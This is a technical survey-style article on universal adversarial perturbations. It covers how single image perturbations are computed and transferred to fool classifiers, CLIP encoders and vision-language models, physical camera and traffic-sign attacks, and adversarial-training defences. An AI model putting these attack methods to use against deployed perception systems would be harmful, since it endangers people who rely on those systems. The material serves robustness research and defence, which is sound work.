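- **Image B:** 0.8a + 0.6b is now 2, which is 2 short. The shortest step is 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which gives (4.1, 1.2). The limit cuts this to (3, 1.2), where the sum is only 3.12, so B keeps its label for now.
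- **Image C:** b is 1.6 short, so v becomes (3, 2.8). This changes C's label and also B's, because the sum is now 4.08. A's label still changes too.

One pass was enough for all three images. If we add an image D that changes its label only when a ≤ −1, no perturbation can fool the classifier on both A and D. If D comes last, the algorithm moves v to (−1, 2.8), which fools the classifier on C and D but no longer on A and B. Every later pass ends with the same 50% fooling rate, so the algorithm never reaches a target of 70%. If D comes first, the pass ends at (3, 2.8) with a fooling rate of 75%.

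The algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, and its result depends on the order of the images. It looks for any universal perturbation within the size limit, not the smallest one.

### Results on six ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images, ten per class on average, to compute one perturbation for each of six networks. They added each perturbation to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the fooling rates in percent for an L-infinity limit of 10. Each row is the network they computed the perturbation for, and each column is the network they tested it on.

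| Computed for | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| VGG-16 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| CaffeNet | 47.7 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 48.4 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

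Each perturbation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on the network it was made for. With the L2 limit of 2,000, the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. The rates on the training images differed from these by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the perturbations also worked on images that weren't used to compute them. A perturbation for GoogLeNet computed from only 500 training images, which leaves at least half of the 1,000 classes without an example, changed more than 30% of the validation labels.

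The direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 had a fooling rate of 85%, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length. According to the group's conference poster, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried perturbations made for one image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet image, but none had a fooling rate above 45%.

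The perturbations also transferred between networks, though they were less effective. The one for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network, while the one for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. Transfer was strongest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The EPFL group concluded that the VGG-19 perturbation would probably fool an unknown network on a new image. However, the group tested only networks that had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs, although their designs differed.

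One network can have many universal perturbations. The group produced five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images. The cosine between any two was at most 0.1, an angle of at least 84 degrees, but all five showed a similar visual pattern. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a value near 0.1 would still be much larger than expected by chance.

GoogLeNet gave perturbed images from many classes the same few wrong labels, although nothing in the algorithm that computes the perturbation favours any particular label. The group drew an arrow from each class to the wrong label that most of its perturbed images received. The resulting diagram split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows pointed to the same label.

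### Changed labels and lost accuracy

The fooling rate doesn't depend on the true label, so it includes images that the network had already misclassified and whose label changed from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation changes the labels of 56 of these and of 24 of the other 30, without correcting any mistake. The fooling rate is 80%. Accuracy falls from 70% to 14%, a loss of 56 percentage points, or 80% of the original accuracy. The error rate under the perturbation is 86%. Papers on universal perturbations differ in which of these measures they report, so their headline figures are often not comparable.

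Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with seven versions that had learned their features from unlabelled images. Under universal perturbations, the ordinary network lost 50% of its original accuracy. The most resistant version, MoCoV3, lost 38%, while MoCoV1, trained with an earlier form of the same method, lost 77%. The training method can therefore make a large difference to a network's vulnerability even when its design stays the same.

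### Faster attacks that need less data

The original algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time. The shortest step for one image can also undo progress on others, as the step for image D did in the example. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant that prioritizes steps in a direction similar to the current perturbation, which raised the fooling rate by 9%.

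Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used linear algebra instead of searching for boundaries. They took the Jacobian matrix J of a hidden layer, which contains the rates of change of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixel values. They looked for the vector v of fixed Lp norm that maximizes the Lq norm of Jv. To a first approximation, this is the perturbation that changes the layer's outputs most. With only 64 images, they obtained a fooling rate of more than 60% on 50,000 images.

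*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) describes a way to find a universal perturbation without training images. The method searches for a perturbation that produces strong responses at every layer, on the assumption that this will drown out the features of any real image. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) extends the approach to networks that outline objects or estimate depth.

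Other researchers trained a second network, called a generator, to produce universal perturbations. The classifier under attack stays fixed, and the generator learns from its responses. One such method, NAG, also rewards the generator for producing perturbations that differ from each other. The most effective methods in the survey are simpler and adjust the perturbation itself by gradient descent on batches of images, as if it were the weights of a network. The table shows fooling rates, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues collected for attacks on a known network.

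| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ImageNet | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| Generator (NAG) | ImageNet | 90.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| Gradient descent (Cos-UAP) | ImageNet | 90.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| *Fast Feature Fool* | none | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | not reported |
| Gradient descent (Cos-UAP) | artificial jigsaw patterns | 87.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 |

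By 2021, an attacker with no photographs could thus do better than the original algorithm on three of these four networks. Results with small training sets also improved. With 500 images, the method in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reached 96% on AlexNet, compared with 49% for the original algorithm.

A high fooling rate on a known network doesn't ensure good transfer to other networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the two go together, but their figures include clear exceptions. One data-free perturbation changed 92.5% of VGG-19's labels but only 39.8% of GoogLeNet's. Another changed fewer labels on VGG-19 (72.8%) but more on GoogLeNet (68.8%).

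### Segmentation, speech and text

Semantic segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". In 2017, Metzen and colleagues found universal perturbations that make such a network output a fixed street scene for any input image. Other perturbations remove all pedestrians from the output and leave the rest unchanged. Universal perturbations also work on networks that output numbers instead of classes, such as the three convolutional networks attacked in *UniAda* (2026), which compute steering and acceleration directly from camera images.

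Researchers adapted the EPFL algorithm to speech to find a single sound that causes errors when added to many recordings. Text needs a different definition, because sentences vary in length and one cannot add a small number to a word. A universal attack on text is usually a fixed sequence of words that changes a classifier's answer when inserted into any input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard helped develop one of the first such attacks in 2019. Zhang and colleagues point out that the early sequences were meaningless, so a reader would easily notice them. Later work produced more natural phrases.

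### Training against a shared perturbation

The EPFL group tried to remove the vulnerability by further training. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure did not help. The rate was 80.0% after the second round and 79% after the third.

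*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggested that the network had probably adapted to the ten fixed perturbations and remained vulnerable to new ones. Computing a new universal perturbation at every training step would solve this but take far too long, so the paper's method divides each batch of training images into small groups and computes one perturbation per group.

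The reasoning rests on a comparison of worst cases. Let L(x + v) be the network's loss on a perturbed image and E the average over images. For a given size limit,

max over v of E[L(x + v)] ≤ E[max over v of L(x + v)].

The left side is the damage from the best universal perturbation, and the right side is the damage when the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each image. The right side cannot be smaller, because the attacker could choose the same perturbation every time. Ordinary adversarial training reduces the right side, so it also protects against universal perturbations, but it prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary and lowers accuracy. If the attacker must use the same perturbation for a group of images, the damage lies between the two.

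To measure the benefit, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest L-infinity size at which a universal perturbation produces an error rate of 75%. The sizes they found are upper bounds on the true minimum. On 200 ImageNet classes, shared training raised the size from 8.4 to 15.0 with no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 with a drop in accuracy from 77.6% to 72.7%. At 25.6, the perturbation was plainly visible. On CIFAR-10, the size rose from 14.9 to 44.1 while accuracy fell from about 93% to 90%.

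Ordinary adversarial training also did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, it scored only about 5 lower than shared training at the same accuracy. Both methods combined accuracy and robustness better than the EPFL group's fine-tuning, and both were much faster, taking 189 seconds per pass through the data compared with 3,118 for fine-tuning.

Defending a network against universal perturbations can weaken its protection against perturbations made for a single image. Mummadi and colleagues tested this on a segmentation network for street scenes, where the attack had to make the network output a chosen false scene. The table gives the size of the perturbation the attack needed, measured in the L-infinity norm.

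| Training | One perturbation for all images | One perturbation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial training | 111.7 | 5.9 |

Without either defence, a universal perturbation of size 19.9 was enough. A perturbation made for one image can erase the edges of objects in it, but a universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know what the image will contain. Mummadi and colleagues think that shared training mainly teaches the network to ignore added patterns.

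Shafahi and colleagues developed universal adversarial training at about the same time, and it requires even less computation. The method keeps a single perturbation throughout training and updates it along with the network's weights. Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether one slowly changing perturbation can adapt quickly enough as the network changes. A later version uses a separate perturbation for each class, which Zhang and colleagues report greatly improves robustness.

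### Vision-language models

Single perturbations still work on more recent models, although their effect varies widely. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *X-Transfer Attacks*, by attacking CLIP encoders. These encoders learn from captioned images to turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. They can classify a photograph by finding the class name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a CLIP encoder to process the image.

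Huang and colleagues looked for a perturbation that changes an image's embedding as much as possible. They optimised it on up to 64 publicly available encoders. At each step, the algorithm picked a few of these, favouring those the perturbation did not yet fool. The L-infinity limit was 12 on the scale of 0 to 255, slightly above the EPFL group's 10.

They then tested the perturbation on nine other encoders. It reduced their accuracy by 75.6% on average over eight sets of images, and by 63.4% on ImageNet. The best earlier method had achieved an average reduction of 51.6%. Using more encoders to compute the perturbation made it more effective, with the reduction rising from 48.4% for one encoder to 69.2% for 16. Attackers therefore benefit from every similar model released to the public.

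The same perturbation had a weaker and less predictable effect on the vision-language models OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2. It reduced their scores for captions and answers by 4% to 67%, with LLaVA losing 25% to 40%. These are small, open models from around 2023, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models of 2026 would respond. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images at once and reports success rates of about 70% against two existing defences.

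Transfer also depends on the network's design. Many newer models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, while those computed on transformers did transfer to convolutional encoders. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limits on transformers. The EPFL group's transfer results all came from convolutional networks, so they may not hold for transformers.

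The perturbations also changed in appearance. Those computed on CLIP encoders often resemble buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text, and the patterns become clearer as the number of encoders grows. The encoders associate these patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese.

### What a real attacker would need

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that adversaries could use universal perturbations fairly easily in real-world settings. An attacker needs a suitable perturbation and a way to add it to the classifier's input. Later methods made suitable perturbations easier to find, because they need few or no images and can use public models in place of the target. Adding the perturbation to the input remains difficult. Someone who can edit the digital image could often replace it with a different one instead. A universal perturbation is most useful to an attacker who can tamper with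 a system only once and wants to remain unnoticed.

A universal perturbation also has to line up with the image. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that standard universal perturbations tend to stop working if they are rotated, rescaled or changed in contrast before they are added to the image. They included such changes in the optimisation, which made the perturbations up to 23% more robust. Their tests were digital, because they could not print transparent stickers at a high enough resolution.

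Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, carried out a physical test. They printed six small dots on a transparent sheet and attached it to a camera lens, so that every picture contained the same faint, blurry spots. A lens cannot reproduce the fine patterns of a digital perturbation, so they photographed 50 printed dots to learn what the camera would record, then searched for the positions and colours that would best mislead a ResNet-50. They filmed real objects from different angles and distances, with 1,000 frames per video.

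| Object | Intended wrong label | Frames with that label | Frames with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | mouse | 548 | 271 |
| Keyboard | space bar | 522 | 320 |
| Street sign | guitar pick | 605 | 194 |
| Street sign | envelope | 525 | 222 |
| Coffee mug | candle | 427 | 330 |

The published counts include no control video without the sticker, but the classifier would be very unlikely to label 605 frames "guitar pick" by chance. The experiment shows that one fixed change to a camera can mislead a classifier from many viewpoints. However, each sticker targets one kind of object, so it is universal in a narrower sense than the EPFL perturbations. The attacker also needed the network's weights and access to the camera.

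In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) scratched the lens or its cover instead of using a sticker, which they note is easy to find when someone inspects the lens. When a bright light such as a headlight hits the scratch, a streak appears in the picture. Simulated streaks in recorded driving scenes made networks that estimate distance place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Real scratched covers also caused substantial errors in experiments. The attack still requires physical access and approximate knowledge of the camera and the type of network.

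Other researchers alter the objects in front of the camera. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) places the same black or white stickers at the same position on every traffic sign. Such attacks don't require touching the camera, but they often have to work on an unknown network. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), physical attacks become much less effective when the target network differs greatly from those used to design them.

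Tests on production cars support this. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using printed patches meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other networks. The comparison is indirect because these patches covered only parts of signs, while universal perturbations alter the whole image.

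Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to the way the cars use their classifiers. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed in every frame where the car could detect the sign. If a perturbation had an independent 80% chance of working on each frame, it would work on ten in a row only 11% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a fooling rate measured on separate photographs can still greatly overstate the danger to a moving car.

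## Why universal perturbations exist

If the decision boundary's orientation near one image were unrelated to its orientation near others, no fixed perturbation could do much better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on most ImageNet images, ten times the limit of 2,000 they had set for universal perturbations. The boundary must therefore have some geometric property that recurs across images. The EPFL group looked for it first in the boundary's orientation and, seven months later, in its curvature.

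### Normal vectors in a common subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the boundary's normal vectors by computing the minimal perturbations of many validation images on CaffeNet, scaling each to length 1 and using them as the columns of a matrix N. The singular values of N measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. N would have only one nonzero singular value for a linear classifier with two classes, because all the normal vectors would be parallel, and its singular values would decline slowly if the vectors pointed in random directions. CaffeNet's declined quickly, which suggests that a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions contains most of the normal vectors' length.

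To test whether this subspace matters, the group drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute N. The vector changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the universal perturbation of the same length. The group attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to the fact that the algorithm searches for the best direction instead of drawing one at random.

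Flat boundaries are enough to account for the 38%. A noise length of 20,000 implies a distance to the boundary of about 50, since √d is about 388. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any direction in that subspace. If every image were 50 from a flat boundary whose normal lay entirely in the subspace, the vector would cross the boundary for about 40% of images. For AlexNet, a similar network, Jetley and colleagues measured an average DeepFool distance of 64, which gives 37%. (DeepFool's relative figure for CaffeNet suggests a distance of 135 if an image has a norm of 50,000, but subtracting the average image first, as Jetley and colleagues did, reduces the norm to about 27,000.)

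In this model, random vectors change at most half of the labels on average, however long they are. This is because if an image has a single flat boundary, a vector v and its opposite −v cannot both move the image across it.

### The theorem for flat boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved two theorems about universal perturbations, one for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 as *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*. To simplify the formulas, both theorems assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, so all lengths are multiples of the minimal distance.

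The flat theorem concerns a universal direction v, which succeeds at an image if either v or −v changes the label. A linear classifier with two equally common classes shows why the definition allows both signs. Images of one class need a push one way and images of the other need the opposite push, so a single vector can fool only half of the images, but v and −v together can fool all of them.

Suppose that S is an m-dimensional subspace, and that the unit normal vector at almost every image has a projection onto S of length at least 1 − ξ. Suppose also that the flat description of the boundary holds around each image up to the distance

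ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e ≈ 2.718. Then there is a vector v of length at most ρ such that v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

The proof uses a vector v chosen at random from those of length ρ in S. Adding v or −v to a given image moves it across the boundary if the component of v along the normal has an absolute value of at least 1. Only the part of the normal inside S contributes to this component, and a bound on random vectors in m dimensions shows that the component is too small with probability at most δ. The average share of fooled images over all choices of v is therefore at least 1 − δ, so the share is at least 1 − δ for at least one v.

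For m = 100, δ = 0.1 and normals entirely inside S, the theorem gives ρ = √271.8/0.1 ≈ 165. On CIFAR-10, random noise typically needs only about √3,072 ≈ 55 times the minimal distance, so the guaranteed universal perturbation is about three times as long as ordinary noise. Noise of that length does not fool 90% of images, however, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. To fool 90% with a flat boundary and a free choice of sign, a random perturbation would need to be about 440 times the minimal distance in the whole space, or about 80 times in the 100-dimensional subspace. Even 80 is too large to explain the observations on ImageNet, where a universal perturbation of length 2,000 is only 30 to 40 times as long as the minimal one and works without a choice of sign.

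The theorem applies better to linear classifiers. Each normal vector is the difference between two classes' weight vectors, so with L classes the normals all lie in a subspace of L − 1 dimensions, or nine for CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that the normals of deep networks typically lie in a subspace with more dimensions than there are classes, and concluded that the flat model only partly explains the vulnerability.

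### The theorem for curved boundaries

Suppose an image is at distance 1 from a boundary that curves around it like a circle of radius 4, which has curvature 0.25. Moving at right angles to the shortest path would never reach a flat boundary, but it reaches this one after a distance of √(4² − 3²) ≈ 2.6, in either direction. If the boundary curves this way along the same direction v near many images, both v and −v are universal perturbations, regardless of how the normals are oriented.

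The curved theorem again uses an m-dimensional subspace S. For each image and each direction v in S, consider the plane that contains v and the shortest path to the boundary. The theorem assumes that, at almost every image, the curvature in this plane is at least κ for a share 1 − β of the directions in S. A quadratic approximation of the boundary must also hold up to the distance

ρ = (1/κ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ.

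Then a single vector of length at most ρ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images. The theorem doesn't require the normals to have anything in common.

The proof also draws v at random from S and averages over images. It inserts the perturbed image into the quadratic formula for the boundary and replaces the curvature by its lower limit κ. The perturbation then crosses the boundary unless v has too large a component pointing away from it. Such a large component is unlikely, because in m dimensions the component of a random unit vector along any fixed direction is rarely more than a few times 1/√m. In the formula for the perturbation's length, the term 1/√κ is the length needed for a sideways step, and the other term adds length in case v points partly away from the boundary.

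For m = 100, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the two terms are 0.98 and 2, so ρ is about 3. This is too low, because the paper's quadratic formula leaves out the factor ½ from the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. With that factor restored, a curvature of 0.25 gives a bound of about 4.8. The table shows how the bounds depend on the dimension of the subspace.

| Dimension m | Flat boundary | Curvature 0.25, as published | Curvature 0.25, with the factor ½ |
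|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 165 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 521 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

A larger subspace helps the attacker if the boundaries are curved and bend just as strongly in the additional directions. If the boundaries are flat, it hinders the attacker, because a random vector in a larger subspace has a smaller component along each normal. The value 0.25 is only an example. If an image is at distance 1 from the boundary, the curvature at the nearest boundary point cannot exceed 1.

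### A subspace built from 100 images

To find positively curved directions that images share, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 LeNet and 100 training images. They computed the Hessian along the boundary at the point nearest each image, averaged the 100 matrices, and kept the m leading eigenvectors. Because averaging preserves the sign of the curvature, contributions largely cancel in directions where the boundary bends towards some images and away from others. The leading eigenvectors are therefore directions in which the boundary bends towards most images.

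Near 1,000 validation images, the average curvature within this subspace was clearly positive for small m. The group then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools most images. If that noise is about 55 times as long as the minimal perturbation, these vectors were about 11 times as long as the minimal perturbation. For small m, they changed nearly 85% of the validation labels. The earlier algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same length from a subspace of normal vectors, built as in the first paper, did not reach such rates.

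The 85% success rate is strong evidence that flat boundaries alone are not the explanation. If random vectors succeed at that rate on average, v and −v must both change the label of about 70% of the images. Flat boundaries could produce this only if most images had another class close by on each side. A boundary that bends around the image has the same effect with only one neighbouring class.

Other parts of the theorem's assumption are less well supported. The curvature the group plotted is not the theorem's κ, because their formula does not divide by the length of the gradient. It also describes the boundary at only one point, whereas the theorem requires the boundary to keep bending along the whole perturbation. Cross-sections of the boundary provide some of the missing evidence. The boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet bend strongly towards the image along universal perturbations from the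 earlier algorithm, even though that algorithm does not use curvature. They are nearly flat along random directions. The group reported fooling rates for the new construction only on LeNet, a small network.

### Diversity, transfer and fine-tuning

The curved subspace also explains why one network can have many universal perturbations, since almost any vector in the subspace can serve as one. Two random vectors in m dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√m, so the five GoogLeNet perturbations, with pairwise cosines of at most 0.1, could be random draws from a subspace of a few hundred dimensions. The perturbations the group drew for CIFAR-10 also had pairwise cosines below 0.1.

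This variety supports Mummadi and colleagues' explanation of why fine-tuning on ten fixed perturbations helped little. A network that learns to resist ten directions in a 100-dimensional subspace remains vulnerable in the other 90. The group had tried to avoid overfitting by fixing only each perturbation's direction during fine-tuning and adjusting its length to each image.

Universal perturbations transfer between networks if the networks have similar curved subspaces. The group compared the subspaces of LeNet and NIN by their principal angles, which measure how closely the best-matching directions in two subspaces agree. The first few angles were very small, much smaller than those between random subspaces. On ImageNet, they took a direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace and found that, along it, VGG-16's boundary also bent towards most of the images they displayed. These comparisons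 explain why a perturbation works on a second network, but not why separately trained networks come to share these directions.

### Positive curvature within a negative average

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, from the same month, the group reported that the principal curvatures near natural images are negative on average. This is compatible with an explanation based on positive curvature, because the explanation requires positive curvature in only a few directions, while the average covers every direction along the boundary. For example, if 50 of LeNet's 3,071 principal curvatures were 1 and the rest were −0.05, the average would be about −0.03, even though the boundary would bend strongly towards the image in 50 directions.

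A universal perturbation can lie entirely within those 50 directions. Many images must also share these directions, which cannot be tested using the average for a single image.

### Curved directions as the basis of classification

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed suppressing the subspace of shared positive curvature, possibly by adding a term to the training objective. Jetley and colleagues argued in 2018 that this would reduce accuracy, because networks use the directions in that subspace to classify images.

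They adapted the EPFL method to look at one class at a time. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to its boundary, averaged the Hessians there and computed the eigenvectors. They then moved images along the most positively curved direction and recorded the class's score. It rose whichever way they moved, and the curve had almost the same shape for most images, shifted up or down. They described this with the approximation

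score(x) ≈ G(s) + H(x⊥),

where s is the component of the image x along the direction and x⊥ is the rest of the image. Because G does not depend on the rest of the image, a large enough step along the direction moves almost any image into the class.

The symmetry of G is another form of the positive curvature in the EPFL theorem, since moving along either v or −v crosses the boundary. Jetley and colleagues suggested that networks learn this symmetry because contrast can reverse in natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so the sign of a pattern often does not help identify the class. Networks trained on MNIST, where the contrast never reverses, may lack this symmetry.

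The researchers tested networks on images projected onto subspaces of more or less curved directions. They also measured how much of the length of several kinds of adversarial perturbation lies in these subspaces. DeepFool, fast gradient sign and universal perturbations all had large components in the subspaces most useful for classification. When the researchers restricted DeepFool's search to one subspace, it found small perturbations only if that subspace also preserved the recognisable appearance of objects. In other subspaces it needed much larger ones.

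Accuracy in the most curved directions was almost the same on training and test images, which is evidence against overfitting as the source of the vulnerability. The gap between training and test accuracy appeared in less curved directions, where the networks were also less vulnerable.

This reading also offers an explanation for the dominant labels, the few wrong labels that a universal perturbation gives to most images. Jetley and colleagues attributed them to the link between particular directions and particular classes. The EPFL group had supposed instead that these classes occupy very large regions of the input space. Fawzi and colleagues' 2017 review supported this by reporting that random images with the same norm as natural images also receive dominant labels. Both explanations can be true, because the original algorithm does not target a particular class and may end up with whichever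 one is easiest to reach.

### Perturbations as dominant features

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied the network's outputs rather than its decision boundary. They fed VGG-19 the image, the perturbation and their sum separately, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. The correlation between the scores for the image or perturbation alone and the scores for the sum indicates how much each contributes to the result.

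They first checked the measure on pairs of photographs. In one example, the sum of two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with the first and 0.19 with the second, and the network labeled the sum "wood rabbit", the same as the first. Among 1,000 random pairs, 445 sums kept the label of one of their two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

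Zhang and colleagues next added a universal perturbation designed to turn every image into a "sea lion". The scores for the perturbed image had almost no correlation with those for the original photograph and correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation alone. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, had left the correlation with the photograph at 0.91. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the image behaves like noise relative to it. The effect was weaker for universal perturbations without a target class.

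If the network's scores for a perturbed image were the sum of its scores for the image and for the perturbation, and those two sets were uncorrelated and equally spread out, each would have a correlation of 0.71 with the sum. The image's correlation would fall to 0.1 only if the perturbation's scores were ten times as spread out. A correlation near zero therefore means that either the network responds extremely strongly to the faint perturbation, or the perturbation also disrupts its response to the image, as Zhang and colleagues believe.

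Perturbations made for a single image behaved differently. The classifier's scores for the perturbation alone correlated little with its scores for the perturbed image. The photograph still had more influence on the perturbed image's scores, even though the label had changed. Such a perturbation seems to form the features of the wrong class only in combination with its image.

If images act only as background noise to a universal perturbation, it should hardly matter which images an attacker uses to compute one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations from ImageNet photographs and from three other photograph collections. On GoogLeNet, averaged over eight target classes, the ImageNet perturbations changed 77.7% of the labels and the others changed 76.4% to 76.8%. The share of images that received the intended label was also nearly constant, at 59% to 60%. But white images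 and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds, so the statistics of natural photographs do matter.

In a 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues argued that such a faint pattern can outweigh a photograph's content in a network's classification because networks are highly sensitive to high frequencies, the fine, rapidly varying detail that people barely notice.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

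These accounts overlap more than their wording suggests. A direction that raises one class's score in almost any image is a feature independent of the image, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and can also be a direction of shared positive curvature. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) presents the EPFL explanation and that of Jetley and colleagues as similar. The two explanations differ on whether curvature is essential and whether the vulnerable directions are also useful.

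Several results show that one can find the directions without measuring curvature. Jetley and colleagues obtained equally useful directions from DeepFool perturbations, using an approach similar to the EPFL group's original analysis of normals. Khrulkov and Oseledets used only the Jacobian of a hidden layer. They examined whether its largest singular value predicts the fooling rate and proposed that value as a measure of a network's robustness. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) continues this approach. The result on shared gradients in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* requires no curvature either.

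These findings are consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the curved subspace did better than the subspace of normals. If the gap between two scores rises on both sides of some point along a direction, the gradient points opposite ways for images on the two sides. Both a decomposition of the normals and the average Hessian will pick out this direction. But the normals also vary along directions in which the boundary bends away from the images, where a random step is less likely to change the label. The average Hessian separates the two kinds of direction by sign. This probably explains why the two subspaces support classification equally well but differ as sources of random universal perturbations.

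The curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues also suggest that gradients and curvature identify related directions, but do not show which of the two makes a network vulnerable.

The evidence that these directions are useful is mixed. Park and Mądry (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, studied perturbations aimed at a chosen class. They found that universal perturbations, unlike ordinary adversarial ones, share two properties with human perception: their meaning is concentrated in local parts of the pattern, and it is largely unaffected by where the pattern appears. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that universal perturbations contain recognisable features. But they contained much less of the information that helps a network classify new images than ordinary perturbations did. Useful directions may therefore explain perturbations made for a single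 image better than universal ones.

The transfer results of Zhang and colleagues are also hard to explain with a simple feature account. On networks of a different design, their "sea lion" perturbations still changed 35% to 60% of the labels but produced the label "sea lion" for fewer than 2% of images, even though a person can make out shapes like sea lions in the patterns. Only the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 gave that label more often, for 45% of images when perturbations were transferred in one direction and 14% in the other. Label changes transfer much better than the "sea lion" label itself, which fits the idea that networks share a set of directions but associate them with different classes.

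## Whether flatter decision boundaries make classifiers more robust

Between 2015 and 2017, the EPFL group gave three accounts of vulnerability that seem to contradict each other. Fawzi and colleagues first attributed vulnerability to classifiers being too inflexible for their task. In the 2016 paper on noise, Fawzi and colleagues found that a nearly flat boundary makes a classifier tolerant of random noise. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues listed low flexibility, linearity and flat boundaries as existing explanations of vulnerability, but argued that strongly curved boundaries cause universal perturbations. In November 2018, the group proposed reducing curvature as a defence.

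Most of the conflict disappears once the quantities are separated.

| Preprint | Quantity it explains | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | average distance to the boundary | inflexible classifiers cannot keep their boundary far from the images if the classes are hard to tell apart |
| 2016 | length of random noise, divided by that distance | the ratio is about √d if the boundary is nearly flat |
| 2017 | length of a universal perturbation, divided by that distance | the ratio is small if the boundary bends towards many images in the same directions |
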